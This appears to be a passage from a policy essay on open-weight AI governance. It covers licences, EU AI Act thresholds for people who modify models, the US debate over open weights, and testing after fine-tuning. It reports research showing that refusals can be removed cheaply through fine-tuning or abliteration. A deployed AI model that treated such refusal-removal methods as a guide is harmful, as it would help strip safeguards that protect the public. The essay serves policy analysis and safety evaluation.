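A licence is a developer's main way to impose conditions on people it doesn't know. Laufer and colleagues found that some people who make derivatives of Gemma-licensed models ignore these conditions.

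Developers have since dropped many of the conditions themselves. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, in the newsletter aicentral, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Qwen 3.6, gpt-oss and Mistral's latest models. GLM-5 uses the similarly permissive MIT licence, and Llama is the only leading family that still has its own licence. Apache 2.0 requires people who pass on modified files to mark them as changed, but neither it nor the MIT licence requires a safety test.

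The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends stricter terms for companies that license a model to a known customer. Its suggested contract requires the customer to report modifications promptly, supply documentation and accept audits. These terms may work when two companies negotiate a deal, but it is hard to see how a developer could audit thousands of anonymous people who have downloaded a file.

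### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, for example by offering it through its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3, which government testers assessed before its weights came out. The delay gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Moonshot could still change its plans. But to learn how K3 behaves after fine-tuning, testers would need early access to the weights or a way to fine-tune the model on Moonshot's servers.

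Anthropic, which doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models, uses a more restrictive version of staged access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets vetted organizations use its cyber models to find and fix security flaws without receiving the weights. This keeps the model under Anthropic's control, but outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments on merging, compression and repair, because these need the weights.

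A middle option is to publish the weights but check who downloads them. Under an open licence, this probably wouldn't limit access for long, because a verified user could legally upload the model somewhere else.

### The EU's rules for open models and people who modify them

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There can be exceptions, both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't.

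Providers have four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results.
- Give useful information to companies that build on the model.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

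Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, on the reasoning that publishing the weights already makes a model transparent. The Commission accepts that the weights don't reveal much about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory. The same argument seems to apply to safety tests, since the weights don't show which prompts the developer tried or how the model did on them, yet open developers need not keep test results. To qualify for the exemption, they do have to publish some information about the model's capabilities and limitations.

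The exemption also requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and identity checks before download if they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country. But people must be free to modify the model without payment "or other restrictions". A developer that required a safety test after every fine-tune might therefore lose the exemption, although the guidelines don't address this case.

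The EU AI Act recognizes that fine-tuning can create a new model, but it doesn't define when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes its provider. The Commission considers them the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

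Even then, the new provider only has to document the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on all the duties for such models. Below the threshold, whoever modifies the model has no duties as a provider and, as Orrick points out, doesn't have to tell the original developer about the change.

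The rule of thumb still appears to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still contained it in April 2026, with the comment that most fine-tuning will not create duties for developers. The EU amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) don't affect people who modify general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

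Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to recall them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A recall would have limited effect on an open-weight model because copies on other people's computers would keep working.

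Makers of variants may still have duties because of what they use the model for. Somebody who turns a variant into a tool for ranking job applicants is providing a high-risk AI system, however little they trained it. Mayer Brown reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for such uses to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also bans AI systems built to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such content. This is closer to a rule about safety after modification, because it depends on the safeguards rather than the amount of training. The ban applies to images, video and audio, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

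### One pass over Dolly and the one-third threshold

To estimate the computation used in training, the Commission suggests the formula

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Llama-3.1-8B. Its training took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and a third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$.

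Now suppose someone fine-tunes it with LoRA on 3 million tokens, which is about one pass over Dolly at 200 tokens per example:

$$C_{\text{tune}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{17}$$

The true figure for LoRA is about a third lower, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. Even without this discount, the share of the threshold is

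$$\frac{C_{\text{tune}}}{C_{\text{parent}}/3} = \frac{3\,D_{\text{tune}}}{D_{\text{parent}}} = \frac{3 \times (3 \times 10^{6})}{15 \times 10^{12}} = 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or less than a millionth. The number of parameters cancels out, so only the amounts of text matter. The maker would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is about 1.7 million passes over Dolly. Yet a single pass was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B more toxic in the Oxford study.

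Fine-tuning on openly harmful data takes even less computation. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with only five passes over 100 examples. If these examples also averaged 200 tokens, the fine-tuning used 100,000 tokens, compared with the 2 trillion on which Meta trained the model. That is about 0.15 millionths of the threshold. Abliteration requires practically no training. By the Commission's formula, training Llama-2-7B took about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so it probably wouldn't count as a general-purpose model anyway.

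If a maker doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation went into the parent, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{23}$, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the parent poses systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lower figure corresponds to about 700 billion tokens. This is lower than the threshold for a maker who knows the parent's computation, but reaching it would still take more than 200,000 passes over Dolly.

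The Commission chose computation as its measure because it is fairly easy to estimate and roughly follows a model's size and the amount of data. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy for capabilities and admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The measure is a reasonable test of whether somebody has built a substantially more capable model. But refusals are a tendency rather than a capability, and someone modifying a model can remove them with almost no computation.

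A small fine-tune could still count in principle, because the underlying question is whether the change is significant. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission wants to assess this case by case. Removing a very capable model's refusals might well change its systemic risk significantly. But the FAQ describes the one-third criterion as if it were the whole rule, so a maker who relied on it would have a decent defence.

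Lowering the threshold doesn't look like a good solution. To cover the Dolly example, the Commission would have to lower it more than a millionfold, and practically every hobbyist would then become a provider, including those whose variants are as safe as the parent model or safer. A duty that depended on how many people use a variant, or on what they use it for, would fit the problem better.

The guidelines contain a better argument for testing by developers. The Commission shifts duties to whoever makes a large enough modification to a systemic-risk model, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects. Presumably, the provider can foresee the effects of modifications below the threshold and should include them in its risk assessment. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is easy to foresee, so on this reading a developer that releases the weights of a systemic-risk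 model would have to consider what happens once someone removes the refusals, although the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

The duty would apply only to the most powerful models, and it is uncertain which those will be. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass $10^{25}$ operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April it had not committed to doing so.

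### The American dispute of July 2026

In the United States, the argument has been about whether to restrict open weights at all, and it started with Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how the Chinese model came close to the best American ones and alarmed Silicon Valley. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered in 2025 putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence before using their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the White House could impose sanctions. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distillation, or using the outputs of another company's model as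 training data.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that the two companies were also warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, 25 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August, the letter had 235 signatories, as Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) noted.

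Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. In the same post, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

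The government doesn't seem to have imposed a ban. In early November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

China's government has encouraged open-source AI, including in its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Chinese companies have a strong position to defend, since Alibaba's Qwen is the model family people modify most. The makers of Qwen variants, many of them presumably outside China, depend on Alibaba's decisions about safety tuning.

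### Arguments about access, competition and control

The signatories argue that access to open weights lets startups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices. Most of the research on fine-tuning and safety is an example. Hawkins and colleagues needed only downloadable weights and a cheap processor to find that fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset makes models more toxic, and they did not need anyone's permission.

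The letter also compares open models with open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. The evidence from variants is less favourable to this comparison, because when a developer improves its instruct model, existing variants don't change unless their makers repeat the fine-tuning or apply a repair. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, and the weak results for tamper-resistant training give that doubt some support. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

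The two sides also disagree about whether powerful models help attackers or defenders more. The signatories argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', at least in cybersecurity. This is plausible, since a company can use a model to find and patch its own flaws before attackers exploit them. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while vaccines and other defences take years. These claims concern different fields, so they could both be right. A developer can measure what a modified model can do in each field, but this won't show how fast hospitals or companies would respond.

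The signatories want to prevent a few companies from controlling AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if open ones became harder to release, and critics quoted by The Next Web consider this its real motive. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restrictions may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Mandatory tests could also favour large companies, since a serious worst-case test requires expert staff and expensive training runs. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, including those of startups and academic groups, which would remove much of this problem. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power.

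Control is probably the strongest argument for open weights. An organization that has downloaded a model, such as a hospital, can keep its data in-house, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without warning. Critics worry that the developer can't withdraw the model from criminals either.

Control matters to governments too, and some American officials see dependence on Chinese models as a danger. The signatories present American open models as the alternative. Amodei argues that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The fragility of refusals is also no reason to single out Chinese models, since Google's Gemma lost safety more consistently than Alibaba's Qwen in Taraghi and colleagues' comparison.

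### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Closed models can also lose their refusals when customers fine-tune them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did after Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca. A company that pays to fine-tune a closed model needs to test it before and after as much as someone who downloads Llama and fine-tunes it.

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider of a closed model can screen the training data, test each fine-tuned model before the customer gets access, monitor requests and shut the model down. OpenAI's checks may be one reason GPT-4o-mini complied less often with harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it. The provider of a closed model may also remain legally responsible for versions that its customers make. The European Commission notes that control over the weights can be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and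 gives fine-tuning through a provider's service as an example.

These advantages depend on the provider using its powers, and outsiders can hardly check whether it does. Monitoring also means the provider can see the customer's requests, so a law firm or clinic with confidential records may prefer to run a model on its own computers. It would then have to do the monitoring itself.

### Accidental drift, deliberate removal and the decision to release

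If refusals weaken by accident, whoever tunes a model should test it and publish the result. The effort should depend on the consequences. A hobbyist who shares an experiment could reasonably write "not tested for safety" on the model card. A company that sells a customer-service variant should compare it with the parent model and repeat the test after compression or merging. The evidence on accidental drift doesn't support a ban on open weights, since closed models drift too and many variants end up about as safe as their parents.

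Testing by the makers of fine-tunes won't stop people who remove refusals on purpose. The developer has to address that risk before release, and it shouldn't count refusals as protection when deciding whether to publish the weights. If a model gives useful help with an attack 1% of the time as released but would do so about half the time without its refusals, the developer should base its decision on the higher rate. If that rate is unacceptable, more safety tuning won't make the release acceptable, but leaving dangerous material out of pretraining might, if a worst-case test confirms that the model lacks the ability.

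Anthropic proposes mandatory tests, but Amodei's post doesn't mention testing modified versions of models. An open-weight model that passes only because it refuses harmful requests would fail once somebody fine-tuned it. A closed model can pass partly because of its refusals and its provider's monitoring, which customers can't remove. Using the same test for both would therefore be too lenient on open models if testers didn't fine-tune them, or too strict on closed models if testers ignored those safeguards.

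A worst-case test also can't determine how much risk is worth accepting. Two developers could agree that a modified model would help some criminals write malware and still disagree about releasing it, because one expects it to help defenders more or thinks criminals already have a model just as good. Whether criminals already have such a model is easier to check, since testers can modify existing open models in the same way and compare the results.
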